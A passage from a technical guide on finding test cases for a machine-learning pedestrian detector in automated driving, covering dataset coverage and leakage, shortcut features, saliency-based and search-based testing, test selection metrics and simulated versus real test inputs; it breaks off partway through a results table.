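Next, the reviewer counts how often each condition occurs. In *nuScenes* (2019), a widely used data set of driving in Boston and Singapore, 19.4 percent of the 40,000 labelled frames show rain and 11.6 percent show night. Given these totals, the share showing both could be anywhere from zero to 11.6 percent. It would be about 2.3 percent, or 900 frames, if rain were equally common by day and by night. The reviewer therefore has to count the rainy night frames directly.

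Frames are also the wrong unit for judging variety. The nuScenes cameras take 12 images per second, so a single person who is in view for ten seconds appears in 120 images.

*Generalized Few-Shot 3D Object Detection of LiDAR Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists 18 wheelchairs in the nuScenes training set and none in the validation set, the part kept for checking models. The validation score therefore doesn't measure how well a model detects wheelchairs, so testers need to construct a test for them. It is more worrying when a type of object is missing from the training set, because there is then reason to expect the model to fail on it.

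### Outliers and rare subclasses

The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests looking at the most typical and the most unusual examples of each class. Some outliers are mistakes, such as a corrupted image. Others are real but rare, and these need a test with several variants because the detector had few similar examples to learn from.

A broad label can hide a rare subclass. For its detection task, nuScenes merges adults, children, police officers and construction workers into one pedestrian class, so a large number of pedestrians may include very few police officers. The reviewer should count each group in the finer labels and write tests for the small ones, such as an officer directing traffic from the middle of a junction. The categories that Liu and colleagues used suggest more tests, including a person pushing an empty wheelchair and a person resting on a walker.

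### Ambiguous and wrong labels

Labellers may disagree about borderline cases, such as a person walking beside a bicycle. The reviewer can find these disagreements by having two people label the same sample separately. Each disagreement needs a test whose expected result does not depend on the label, as in test 5.

Labelling rules can also create boundaries worth testing. One example requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues limits labelled pedestrians to those at most 70 percent hidden. If labellers skip anyone more hidden than that, training treats those people as background and penalises the detector for reporting them. This gives testers a reason, which they lack for a dividing line drawn by experts, to expect the detector's behaviour to change at 70 percent. They should therefore try people who are 60, 70 and 80 percent hidden. The invented car's requirement covers every pedestrian in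 its path, so a miss at 80 percent is still a failure.

Some labels are inconsistent. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into categories, and found 789 validation images that also appeared in the training set, 778 of them with a different label in each set. A standard classifier, ResNet-50, scored 80 percent on the whole validation set, 29 percent on those 778 images and 100 percent on the 11 whose labels agreed. It had apparently memorised the training labels, so its answers counted as errors when the validation label differed.

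Duplicates are an unusual sample, and both labels may be defensible where a photograph shows two objects, so this does not mean that 98.6 percent of ImageNet's labels are wrong. Even so, a reviewer should check the label before attributing a failure to the model. If the same labelling mistake recurs, reviewers should construct a test whose expected result several people have agreed on.

### Duplicates and leakage

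Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training. Ramos and colleagues looked for it by using an existing model to turn each image into a list of numbers, then comparing the lists. They counted two images as identical if the similarity was at least 0.98, and as nearly identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. All seven data sets they examined had some leakage. In the worst case, 10.7 percent of a benchmark's test images also appeared, exactly or nearly, in LAION, a set of about 400 million images from the web. The true rates may be higher, because their thresholds missed most cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered copies.

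A model trained on LAION was 54.2 percent accurate on the ImageNet validation set. It was 67.7 percent accurate on the 2,281 images with near-copies in LAION, against 54.8 percent on a random sample of the same size. The comparison with a random sample does not rule out that the leaked images were easier. ResNet-50's results on matching and conflicting labels are better evidence of memorisation. Leaving out the leaked images lowered the overall score by 0.6 points, so leakage can badly distort the result for a small group while barely affecting the average.

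In driving data, leakage usually comes from video. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), one engineer reports pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, 70 percent for training and 30 percent for validation. Neighbouring frames of the same street then end up in both sets. Liu and colleagues divided their data more carefully, but their third recording still supplied frames for training, validation and testing, and all three recordings show the same car park on the same day.

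Training and test data can also overlap in location. According to *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), more than 80 percent of the nuScenes validation and test samples were recorded within 5 metres of a training sample. Some of the models in the study, which draw a map of the road from sensor data, lost more than 45 points of mean average precision (out of 100) when tested away from the training locations. Memorising a place helps a map-drawing model directly, so a pedestrian detector would probably lose less.

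Babu and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners at one carmaker. All six who worked on data and models had encountered data leakage, in industry or in academic projects, but the two designers and two verification engineers had not. The people who write safety tests may be the least likely to recognise it. One warning sign from the interviews is a surprisingly good score on a situation with little training data. The engineers' remedies were to split data by time and place, check new images for similarity, and keep a fixed evaluation set from entirely different locations.

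If test data has leaked into the training data, the team needs new held-out data before it can trust the score. It should also repeat the scenarios that the detector has passed, using streets that do not appear in the training data. If the detector started from a network pre-trained on undisclosed web images, nobody can search those images for copies of the test images, so testers should use newly taken, unpublished pictures.

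### Features that accompany the label by accident

The reviewer also compares the labels with all the other recorded information, such as the camera, street, hour and nearby objects. Anything that nearly always accompanies a label, like the snow behind the bears, could become a shortcut for the model.

Each suspicious pairing needs two tests, one with the labelled object without its companion and one with the companion alone. If most wheelchair users in the data are near a hospital entrance, one test shows a wheelchair user far from any hospital and the other shows a hospital entrance with nobody there.

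The National Academies note that developers who anticipate such a correlation can design the data to break it. The Montreal recordings partly do this, because the volunteers swapped aids during each session, so a model could not learn to recognise a wheelchair user by one student's coat.

Only an inspection of the model can show whether it relies on a pairing found in the data. Similarly, the Safety Critical Systems Club cites statistical differences between training and test data that had no discernible effect on performance. A finding from a data review is a reason to test the component, and counts as a fault only if the component fails.

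### The defect-based method of Sahu and Carlan

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, turned much of this into a procedure. They borrowed the idea from ordinary software, where testers start from a known kind of fault, such as division by zero, and look for inputs that would expose it. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of data quality and identify the kind of defect it addresses.
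2. Take the measurement, and add data if the result is below the target.
3. Run the component on the new data. If its performance falls, the data has exposed a weakness and is worth keeping.
4. If needed, repeat with another measure to find other kinds of defect.

They tried it on a component that recognises stop signs and another that marks railway tracks in images. The railway component's score is the overlap between predicted and labelled areas, averaged over the classes.

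| Component and score | Added to the test data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, share missed | Snow | 3.33% | 32.6% |
| Stop signs, share missed | Synthetic images that activate new combinations of the network's units | 3.33% | 98.33% |
| Railway tracks, overlap | Fog | 57.68% | 43.87% |
| Railway tracks, overlap | Random noise | 57.89% | under 5% |

The railway study also shows how counting label pairs can mislead. The test images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs, or 99.7 percent, but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. Fog had no label, so its absence from the images did not lower the figure.

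Sahu and Carlan had no resources to collect new images, so they added artificial fog to the same test images. A change of scene therefore cannot explain the fall in the score, but the component may react differently to real fog.

A fall in the score shows only that the new test data is harder. Entirely black images would also pass step 3. The new data is better only if the added condition occurs within the operational design domain and the expected result is still correct. Fog on a railway easily meets the first requirement. The case for the random noise is weaker because the study does not link its strength to a real camera fault, and the synthetic stop-sign images may not resemble anything on a road. Sahu and Carlan accept that testers should check whether artificial attacks could occur in use.

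Another, less obvious flaw in step 3 is that using it as a filter discards the tests that the component passes. A test that fills a stated gap is worth keeping whatever the result. If the railway component had coped well with fog, for example, that would have been useful evidence about a condition nobody had tested.

### Corner cases defined by distance from the training data

Engineers call rare and difficult situations corner cases, and usually sort them into categories drawn up by hand. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that such categories ignore what the model has learned from. One existing scheme treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated cars on sale drive themselves only in traffic jams. They propose a definition based on the training data. An image x with label y is a corner case if

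P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of images and labels in the training data. They distinguish two types. In a semantic corner case, part of the scene contains something new, such as a bear on the road. In a covariate corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole image looks different, as in fog. Under this definition, a situation stops being a corner case once the training data includes it.

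One method for finding covariate corner cases runs every training image through part of a trained network and reduces each image to a list of average activations. It does the same for a new image, then measures the distance between that image's list and the list for its 50th-nearest training image. A large distance suggests a corner case.

They tested this with a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes without bad weather. A score of 100 means that every unusual image ranked as more unusual than every ordinary one, and 50 means that the ranking was no better than chance. The method scored about 99 or more on artificial rain, on real bad weather and on Indian roads, but 85 on artificial fog. Light fog was hard to detect but did little harm to the network's performance, while thick fog was easy to detect and did more harm.

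Those fog results suggest that distance might indicate danger, but they cover only three fog densities, and other results in the same paper are evidence against this. The method scored 99.85 on A2D2, a driving data set chosen as a minor change from Cityscapes, so it separated a minor change as cleanly as bad weather. In another experiment, Schmidt and colleagues added fog to images of objects lying on the road. As the fog thickened, one network's average precision at finding the objects fell from 55.8 to 50.1, while another's rose from 66.6 to 69.6.

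A scene can also be dangerous even if the training data contains many like it, such as a child running out from behind a parked car. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition excludes familiar but risky scenarios, which they consider mainly a matter of how the car should behave.

Distance is still useful for searching because it can help find conditions that nobody has listed. A team could collect unlabelled video from its test cars, pick out the images farthest from the training data, and have experts judge which of them show a hazard. Such a search might have revealed that fog was missing from the railway data.

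### Wheelchair users in the running example

Suppose the invented detector's training data contains 900 wheelchair users, with each person counted once however many frames they appear in.

| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 610 | 140 | 6 | 4 |
| Dusk | 72 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Night | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking only pairs of attributes would miss the lack of wheelchair users at night in rain. The data includes 57 wheelchair users at night and 151 in rain, and suppose it also includes 1,300 other pedestrians at night in rain. Every pair is then present, and only the count for all three attributes together is zero. The other four combinations with a count of zero also need tests, but rain at night is more common than fog or snow in most towns, so it comes first.

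According to the collection records, a camera car recorded 49 of the 57 night-time wheelchair users outside one brightly lit hospital entrance, on two evenings. The team split the frames at random, so the same people also appear in the held-out data. The detector misses fewer wheelchair users at night than by day, the kind of surprisingly good result the carmaker's engineers had learned to distrust. Labellers also disagreed about people pushing empty wheelchairs. These findings lead to five new tests, which continue the numbering of the earlier six and again have the car approaching at 50 km/h.

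| Test | Finding | Input | Expected result | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | No wheelchair users at night in rain | Wheelchair user crossing an unlit street, night, rain | Report before 27 m | R1 |
| 8 | Most night-time examples are at a hospital entrance | Same person and chair on a residential street, night, dry road | Report before 20 m | R1 |
| 9 | The hospital entrance may act as a shortcut | The same hospital entrance with nobody there, night, dry road | No braking | R2 |
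| 10 | The same people are in the training and held-out data | New wheelchair users, in their own chairs, on streets absent from the training data, night, dry road | Report before 20 m | R1 |
| 11 | Labellers disagreed | Adult pushing an empty wheelchair across the road, day, dry road | Report before 20 m, under any label for a person | R1 |

If the detector fails test 7, three similar cases can help the tester find out which condition is responsible: the same wheelchair user on the same street on a dry night, the same person there by day in rain, and a walking adult there at night in rain. If the detector handles all three, the combination is the likely problem, and adding training examples of it is an obvious remedy. If it also misses the walking adult, the problem is probably rainy nights in general, and adding only examples of wheelchair users is unlikely to fix it.

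## Reviewing the trained model to find test cases

A reviewer who finds a suspicious pairing in the data, such as wheelchair users and one hospital entrance, has to examine the detector to see whether it relies on that pairing. In a draft specification on the verification and validation of AI systems, ISO/IEC (2025) treats such analysis as a complement to testing and notes that the results of the analysis can lead to additional test cases.

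Much of this work requires access to the model's internal parameters, its activations or the versions saved during training. A carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier may be able to review only the outputs unless the contract provides for this access.

### Settings, training records and errors

Starting with the design takes the least effort. Suppose the hypothetical detector receives images 640 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view. The camera's focal length is then 320 ÷ tan 30°, or about 554 pixels.

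height in the image = focal length × real height ÷ distance

On a wet road, the detector must report a pedestrian by the time they are 27 metres away. At that distance, a child 1.1 metres tall is 23 pixels tall in the image. If the network divides the image into cells of 32 pixels, the child is shorter than one cell. The resulting test case is a small child in plain view on a wet road, about 30 metres away.

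Another common setting makes a detector discard any box that overlaps heavily with one with a higher confidence score, so that it does not report the same person twice. This could also remove the box around a child who is directly in front of an adult. To check, a tester can have the adult stand still at the roadside while the child walks out from in front of them.

Some design choices cannot be checked with a quantitative measure. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, suggest requiring that developers justify such choices and that a set number of independent experts approve the reasoning. Testers can also use the written justification, because each assumption in it is a candidate for a test.

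The training record shows how the loss changed over time. If it kept falling on the training images while rising on the validation images, the model had begun to overfit and needs the same tests on new streets as it would if data had leaked. The record also lists any artificial variations that developers added to the images. If they varied the brightness but never the sharpness, it is worth testing the model on blurred images.

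The detector's errors are more direct evidence. To find weaknesses that no label describes, some testers use software to group the errors by appearance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives and Distribution Shifts*, turned each input the model got wrong into a list of features and looked for dense clusters. To check that the errors in a cluster had a single cause, they retrained the model on 85 percent of the cluster. Accuracy on the rest of it improved by 67 to 87 percent on average, depending on the data set, compared with 16 to 32 percent on other clusters. The gap is wide, though they tried only three clusters per data set. A reviewer can look through a cluster, work out what its images have in common, and test the detector on new images that share it.

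Confidence scores help explain individual misses. When the system draws no box around a pedestrian, the reviewer lowers the detection threshold to see what it rejected. A box just below the threshold suggests that small changes could alter the result, so the tester should vary the scene slightly and see how often the system misses the pedestrian. If no box appears even at a very low threshold, adjusting it will not help, and the tester should try the system on other people of similar appearance.

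The reviewer should also check whether the confidence scores match the results. About 90 percent of the boxes with a confidence of 90 percent should contain a pedestrian. If only 70 percent do at night, any function that relies on the score, such as the decision to brake, needs testing at night.

### A checklist of typical errors

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 concerns in four categories: the open world, the data, the network and its evaluation. It uses the same chain of causes as ISO 21448. For example, if developers train a network without any examples of a certain kind of stop sign, the network may misread that sign on the road, and the car may fail to stop. But if the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, no harm follows. A reviewer should therefore trace a weakness through to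 the car's behaviour before giving its test a high priority.

Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch also argue against starting only from wrong outputs, because different causes can produce the same wrong output and need different remedies. The checklist below applies some common concerns to the pedestrian detector.

| Typical error | Sign during the review | Test to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Far fewer misses on training images than on held-out ones | Familiar scenarios with new people on new streets |
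| Shortcut | The background strongly affects the output | The same person with and without the background feature |
| Backdoor | The data or starting network came from an untrusted source, or a few images activate the network unusually | The suspected trigger, such as a sticker, added to scenes the detector normally handles |
| Fragile boundary | Tiny changes to an image reverse the output | Small, realistic changes in position, light and pose around one scene |
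| Overconfidence | Wrong detections have high scores | Statues, costumes and other unfamiliar objects |
| Instability over time | Detections flicker between frames | Continuous video of one person crossing |

Backdoors are the hardest of these to rule out. The attacker chooses the trigger, so trying a hundred stickers without effect proves little.

Lists like this are less mature than those for ordinary software, partly because their entries are so broad. A division by zero happens at a particular line of code, and a tester knows which input will expose it. "Lack of robustness", one of the concerns that Schnitzer and colleagues discuss, isn't tied to a particular line of code or a known input. They break each concern down into requirements that someone can check with a yes or no. For a driverless train, robustness becomes performance in specific conditions such as fog and heavy rain. For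 the invented detector, one requirement might be that moving a pedestrian sideways by 10 centimetres changes the result in no more than 1 of 200 pairs of images.

The lists are also still growing. Bosch's list went from nine entries in an earlier version to 14 after discussions with safety experts, and Schnitzer and colleagues tell users to add new concerns as they find them. Experts can identify an error through discussion, but they need records of failures in service to establish how often it occurs.

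### Does the detector rely on kerbs?

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influence a model's output. Many methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Suppose a reviewer makes maps for 50 correct detections by the invented detector, and 31 of the maps show the kerb by the pedestrian's feet among the most influential areas.

The detector may treat a kerb as evidence of a pedestrian because most people in the training data stood near one. It may instead use the kerb only to place the bottom edge of the box, which would be harmless. Or it may respond to the feet, and the map may be too coarse to separate them from the kerb. The map alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. If the detector does rely on kerbs to recognise pedestrians, it could miss wheelchair users, who often cross where the kerb is lowered, and people on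 streets with no kerb.

The reviewer therefore writes four tests, all by day on a dry road with the car at 50 km/h.

| Test | Input | Expected result | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Adult stepping off a kerb to cross | Report before 20 m | R1 |
| 13 | The same scene with the kerb edited out | Report before 20 m | R1 |
| 14 | The same scene with the kerb left in and an equal area of wall edited out | Report before 20 m | R1 |
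| 15 | The same kerb with nobody there | No braking | R2 |

Suppose testers run tests 12 and 13 on 200 different scenes:

| | Detected without kerb | Missed without kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Detected with kerb | 176 | 19 |
| Missed with kerb | 2 | 3 |

The miss rate rises from 2.5 percent with the kerb to 11 percent without it. Only the 21 scenes in which the result changed provide evidence about the kerb's effect. Of these, 19 were misses only without the kerb and 2 were misses only with it. If the kerb made no difference, each scene would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 4,500 trials.

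Editing an image can leave unnatural traces that might themselves cause misses, so test 14 checks for this. If the detector misses 6 of the 200 pedestrians (3 percent) when part of the wall is edited out, editing explains little of the increase, and reliance on kerbs becomes the likely cause. A trial on a real street without kerbs would strengthen the case. If the miss rate in test 14 also rises to 11 percent, the increase can be explained by the editing, and the tests give no evidence that the detector relies on kerbs.

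The results could also count against the reviewer's suspicion. If the detector missed five of the 200 scenes only without the kerb and four only with it, there would be no sign that it relies on the kerb. A small effect could still exist, since 200 pairs are far too few to reveal one extra miss in every 1,000 encounters. Test 15 covers the opposite danger, that a kerb alone is enough to cause a false detection.

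### Searching where the model is sensitive

A tester can use software to search for changes that alter the model's output instead of writing every variation by hand. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) combines such a search with saliency maps in a method called BayesWarp. The method starts with an image that the model classifies correctly and selects the most influential tenth of its pixels. It then draws boxes round groups of these pixels, merges boxes that are close together, and limits their total area to 60 percent of the image. It changes only pixels inside this area.

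The search lays a coarse grid over the area, with 4 × 4 cells for large photographs, and changes the pixel values smoothly across it. It aims to move the model from its original answer towards a chosen alternative, the target. Each attempt gets a score:

score = w × target confidence − (1 − w) × original confidence

w = target confidence ÷ (target confidence + original confidence)

If the model is 90 percent confident in "dog" and 5 percent in "wolf", the score is −0.85. If it is 50 percent confident in "dog" and 45 percent in "wolf", the score is −0.05. At first w is small, so the search focuses mainly on lowering the model's confidence in "dog". As confidence in "wolf" rises, raising it further counts for more.

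After each attempt, a Bayesian statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the score of 32 possible next changes and how uncertain each estimate is. BayesWarp picks the change with the highest sum of estimated score and uncertainty, which favours both promising changes and those with uncertain scores. BayesWarp later repeats the search with other target classes to find different failures.

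Duan and colleagues tested six image classifiers, starting from 100 images per data set and allowing 10,000 changes per image. These are the results for ResNet-50, trained on the large ImageNet collection:

| Method | Failures found | Starting images with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| BayesWarp with one type of saliency map | 5,604 | 100% |
| The same search over the whole image | 2,914 | 52% |
| Random changes within the influential area | 280 | 5% |

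Restricting the search to the influential area nearly doubled the number of failures, which is good evidence that the saliency maps identify pixels that influence the model's output. Guiding the search had an even larger effect. However, the three types of saliency map they tried gave different results, and Duan and colleagues found some maps coarse and others fragmented. A reviewer should compare at least two types before drawing conclusions about something as narrow as a kerb.

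A "failure" here means that the model's answer changed, and nobody confirmed that the new answer was wrong. A separate learned model rated 71.3 percent of the failures as highly similar to the original image, so most probably still show the same object, but this second model may also misjudge some kinds of images.

It is also unclear how many of these failures would happen in use, because no camera produces a 4 × 4 grid of altered brightness. The reviewer has to find a realistic equivalent for each change. If the detector misses a pedestrian whose legs have been darkened, the reviewer might test it with the shadow of a parked van across the legs. A change with no realistic equivalent still belongs in robustness testing, but it should not displace a test of something that drivers meet every week.

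### Rules from neuron activations

Every neuron in a network produces a number, its activation, for each input. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that looks for simple rules in these numbers. A rule might state that whenever neuron 12 is above 0.4 and neuron 31 is below 2, the network gives a wrong answer. In general:

if the activations in layer L satisfy pattern σ, the output has property P

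The tool finds and checks rules in four steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the activations in one layer, usually near the output.
2. Label each input according to whether the property holds, for instance whether the network was correct.
3. Train a decision tree to predict this label from the activations. Every path through the tree that ends with only one label becomes a rule.
4. Measure the rule's accuracy on separate data and, where possible, try to prove it.

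For the invented detector, the property could be that it missed the pedestrian. The reviewer would collect the images that satisfy a rule and look for something they share, such as people standing beside lamp posts. The reviewer would then test this suspicion with new images of people beside lamp posts and of the same people away from them.

Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a small network that reads handwritten digits. One rule for predicting errors was right every time on the training data. On the test data, the network misclassified 80 percent of the images that satisfied the rule, but the rule caught only 30 percent of all errors. A reviewer could use such a rule as a lead for finding errors.

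To prove a rule, the tool calls a solver, a program that searches mathematically for an input that satisfies the pattern but gives a different output. The rule holds if the solver proves that no such input exists. The tool proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. In a 20-minute attempt to prove a rule for the digit 2, it ruled out six of the nine wrong answers but ran out of time on the other three.

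A proof of this kind applies only within the range of pixel values and activations found in the training images that satisfied the rule. It guarantees that the network will answer "5", but not that the answer is correct, since the image could be a scribble that no person would read as a 5. When a proof fails, the tool tries a smaller region and finally a single example, for which the proof always succeeds. Anyone who receives a "proved" rule should therefore ask how large a region the proof covers.

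The method did much worse on CLIP, a large model that matches images to captions. Gopinath and colleagues used 400 images of cars and trucks that CLIP had classified correctly and 97 that it had misclassified. A single layer produced 263,168 activations per image. All the training images that satisfied a rule for predicting errors were misclassified, but only 36 percent of the test images that satisfied it were. The accuracy of a rule for predicting correct answers fell from 100 percent on the training images to 67 percent on the test images.

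These rules were hardly better than chance, although Gopinath and colleagues think they show potential. The reported percentages imply a test set of 100 correct and 49 wrong classifications, so choosing images at random would yield 67 percent correct answers and 33 percent errors. Because the study had more than 500 activations for every image, a decision tree could easily find a few that separated the training images by luck. More errors to learn from would help, but CLIP classified 98 percent of the original 5,173 images correctly. A good safety-critical detector would present the same difficulty because it too would make few errors from which to find rules.

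### Turning counterexamples into readable descriptions

A solver can find counterexamples, which are inputs that break a rule. A counterexample often lies close to a boundary between two answers, so it may reveal a fragile decision. But the solver returns it as thousands of pixel values, and an engineer cannot tell from these what went wrong. Counterexamples from a simulator are easier to interpret because the tester knows how each scene was set up.

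One way to describe them is to put every scene in a table, with a row for each scene and a column for each condition. Here are four rows from an invented table for the pedestrian detector:

| Scene | Light | Distance | Clothing | Nearest post | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | Dusk | 24 m | Dark | 0.3 m | Missed |
| 342 | Day | 31 m | Light | 0.2 m | Missed |
| 343 | Day | 31 m | Light | 2.5 m | Detected |
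| 790 | Night | 22 m | Dark | 0.4 m | Missed |

The misses have different light, distances and clothing, but in all of them the person is close to a post. A pattern in four rows could be misleading, so the tester checks the whole table. Suppose it has 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, 150 of which show a person within half a metre of a post. The detector misses 30 of those 150 people (20 percent) and 10 of the other 850 (1.2 percent). A road-safety specialist can understand and question the description "misses people standing beside posts". If the table has many columns, a decision tree can search for such descriptions, as it does for activations, but its rules will refer to light and distance instead of numbered neurons.

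The passing scenes are essential. If the tester kept only the 40 failures and 35 of them were at night, night would look like the cause even if 35 in every 40 scenes tested were at night. The passing and failing scenes must also come from the same sampling process. A guided search such as BayesWarp keeps returning to places where it has already found failures, so the proportions in its results are a poor estimate of the proportions on the road.

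Any description is limited to the columns in the table. If the true cause is a vertical edge of any kind, but the table has a column for posts and none for door frames, the description will be too narrow. The follow-up test should therefore put the same person beside a post, a door frame and a tree, and then in the open.

### Choosing which images to examine

A test fleet records far more images than people can label. Test selection metrics use the model's outputs or activations to select which images to label. Simple metrics select the images on which the model is least confident. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) compares a new input's activations with those of training examples from the same class and from other classes, and gives higher scores to inputs that seem unusual for their own class.

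Zhang and colleagues compared 15 metrics on 13 models in 30 settings. The data were handwritten digits, film reviews, Android apps and road images for predicting steering angles. Some test sets matched the training data. In others, half the inputs were affected by one of five kinds of shift: corruption, deliberate attack, the passage of time, a different source, or a different mix of labels. Each metric selected 50 to 200 inputs.

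In the 22 classification settings, DSA found the most errors, an average of 105 among 125 chosen inputs, while random selection found about 16. But estimates of the models' accuracy based on DSA's choices would have been wrong by 73 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for random selection. Four metrics designed to estimate accuracy also did worse than random selection. The ranking of the metrics changed little from one kind of shift to another.

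The number of errors can also be misleading, because many may have the same cause. For one model that classified film reviews, DSA found about 119 errors, but they fell into only 2.5 clusters on average. A metric called DAT, which mixes uncertain inputs with randomly chosen unfamiliar ones, found 31 errors in 7.5 clusters. DAT would have given a reviewer more ideas for new tests and far fewer errors to read. DSA cannot be applied to the steering models, because they have no classes. Neuron coverage, which favours inputs that activate more of the network, was the best metric for finding errors in those models, but its estimates of performance were off by 20 points.

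A model's behaviour during training offers another clue. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, look for inputs on which saved versions of the model disagree. Their method draws on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The model's internal representations of each class gather tightly round a central point, and the directions of the classes spread out at nearly equal angles. The method measures how much these angles vary in each saved version, then picks 30 versions with a wide range of values, always including the final one. For each input it calculates:

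instability = average, over the saved versions, of half the total difference in class probabilities from the final version

margin = highest probability − second-highest probability

Suppose an earlier version gave "cat" 30 percent and "dog" 70 percent, and the final version gives them 60 and 40. The difference between the two versions is 0.3, and the final version's margin between the two classes is 0.2. The method puts instability and margin on a common scale and ranks inputs with high instability and a small margin first.

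Liu and colleagues tested this method on 14 combinations of model and data set, using five image and two text data sets. It scored 0.81 to 0.99, where 1 means that every error is ranked ahead of every correct answer. It was the best of 13 methods in 13 of the 14 combinations, but in ten of those its lead over the next best was less than 0.02. On images altered by deliberate attacks, a method that learns from labelled errors did slightly better, averaging 0.946 against 0.937. The new method also needs the saved versions, and on one of the largest models it took 374 seconds to rank the images, compared with 19 seconds for simple confidence scores.

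The largest lead, 0.844 against 0.748, came from a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Neural collapse cannot explain this lead, because two classes have only one angle between them. The variation in angles is therefore zero for every saved version, and the method cannot use it to choose among them. Disagreement between versions may still be a useful signal, but a detector that only separates pedestrians from background would gain nothing from the geometric part of the method.

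The two comparisons also disagree about DSA. On film reviews, Zhang and colleagues found that it caught nearly twice as many errors as simple uncertainty scores, but Liu and colleagues found almost no difference. Their models and implementations differed, and either could explain the disagreement. Before relying on a metric, a team should try it on a few thousand labelled images from its own detector and count the errors it finds and their distinct causes.

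## Producing test inputs and deciding the expected results

A detector receives camera images, so an engineer has to turn "wheelchair user crossing an unlit street, night, rain" (test 7) into a precise scene. Suppose the car starts each run 80 metres before the crossing point. At 50 km/h, it gets there in 5.8 seconds, so a wheelchair user moving at 1 metre per second must start 5.8 metres to the side to meet it. At 20 images per second, the detector receives about 76 images before the car reaches the 27-metre limit. The engineer also chooses the chair, the clothes, the strength of the rain and the headlight setting, and decides which of these to vary between runs.

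Testers also have to decide how much of the car to include. A fixed series of images is enough to show when the detector reports the person. To test braking, testers need images that change as the car slows down, which requires a simulator or a real vehicle. Engineers call this closed-loop testing. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, notes that the two approaches can differ on which inputs cause failures.

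### Five sources of inputs

| Method | Cost | Control | Realism | Evidence that it is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a recording | Low if one exists, high if the scene is rare | None | High, if the camera matches | Correct labels, and no overlap with the training data |
| Stage the scene | High for every run | Good for positions, poor for weather | Real sensor, but often dummies and artificial rain | The props look right to the sensor |
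| Simulate it | High to set up, low per run | Almost complete | Depends on how well the simulator models light, sensors and vehicle | Results agree with matching real runs |
| Alter a real image | Low | Good for one feature at a time | Mostly real, with possible traces of editing | The label still holds, and editing alone causes no failures |
| Generate an image | Low per image | Loose | Varies | People confirm what the image shows and that it looks real |

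A recording is usually the best test input if one exists. We are unlikely to find one for test 7, since none of the 900 wheelchair users in the invented training data appeared at night in rain.

Test designers can now alter a real image by generating a new version of it. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a real image and uses one model to describe it in words. A language model then picks out details that can change without affecting the correct answer, such as the weather, and rewrites the description. An image generator makes a new picture from the rewritten description, following the original's outlines to keep everything in place. The experiment with 10,000 driving images took 24 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 9 seconds per image.

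Five people checked each image in several samples, and Baresi and colleagues discarded an answer unless at least four agreed. Of 300 randomly chosen pictures of objects, all but one still matched their label. Of 100 pictures that a classifier had got wrong, 82.7 percent were valid tests. These results are hard to reconcile, because the classifier got 53 percent of all the generated pictures wrong. If about 17 percent of those errors came from invalid pictures, at least 9 percent of all the pictures were invalid, and a random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 of them. The study used two types of question, which may explain the discrepancy. A tester should plan for the worse figure, because it comes from the classifier's failures, which someone will have to act on.

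Generating the images sometimes removed pedestrians. Another sample included 15 driving images with pedestrians. The raters reached agreement on 13, and the pedestrians were still there in 11. The model under test made 34 percent more errors on pedestrians in the generated images than in the originals, but some of those errors may have been failures to detect people who were no longer in the image.

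### Whether simulated results hold in reality

A car can pass tests in a simulator that is easier than reality and then fail them on the road. A simulator that is harder than reality, or just different, creates false alarms, and engineers waste time on faults in the simulator. Of the 235 studies in the review, 94 percent checked or measured how well the simulation matched reality. Only 61 of them measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. A study can therefore show that its simulated images look more real without showing that the car behaves the same way in simulation as on the road.

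How good a simulator has to be depends on the test. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator adequate for testing route planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. Ashmore and colleagues write that a simulator for normal testing must represent the real world, but one that produces random inputs for robustness testing only has to work as intended.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared real and simulated results directly. They drove a small vehicle round indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulated copy. They also tried two mixtures. In one, the real vehicle moved but received simulated sensor data. In the other, it received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. One driving system was a neural network that steered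 from camera images. The other found obstacles with a depth sensor and a conventional clustering algorithm. These are the numbers of failed runs:

| System and track | Real | Simulated | Real vehicle, simulated sensor data | Real vehicle, virtual obstacles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
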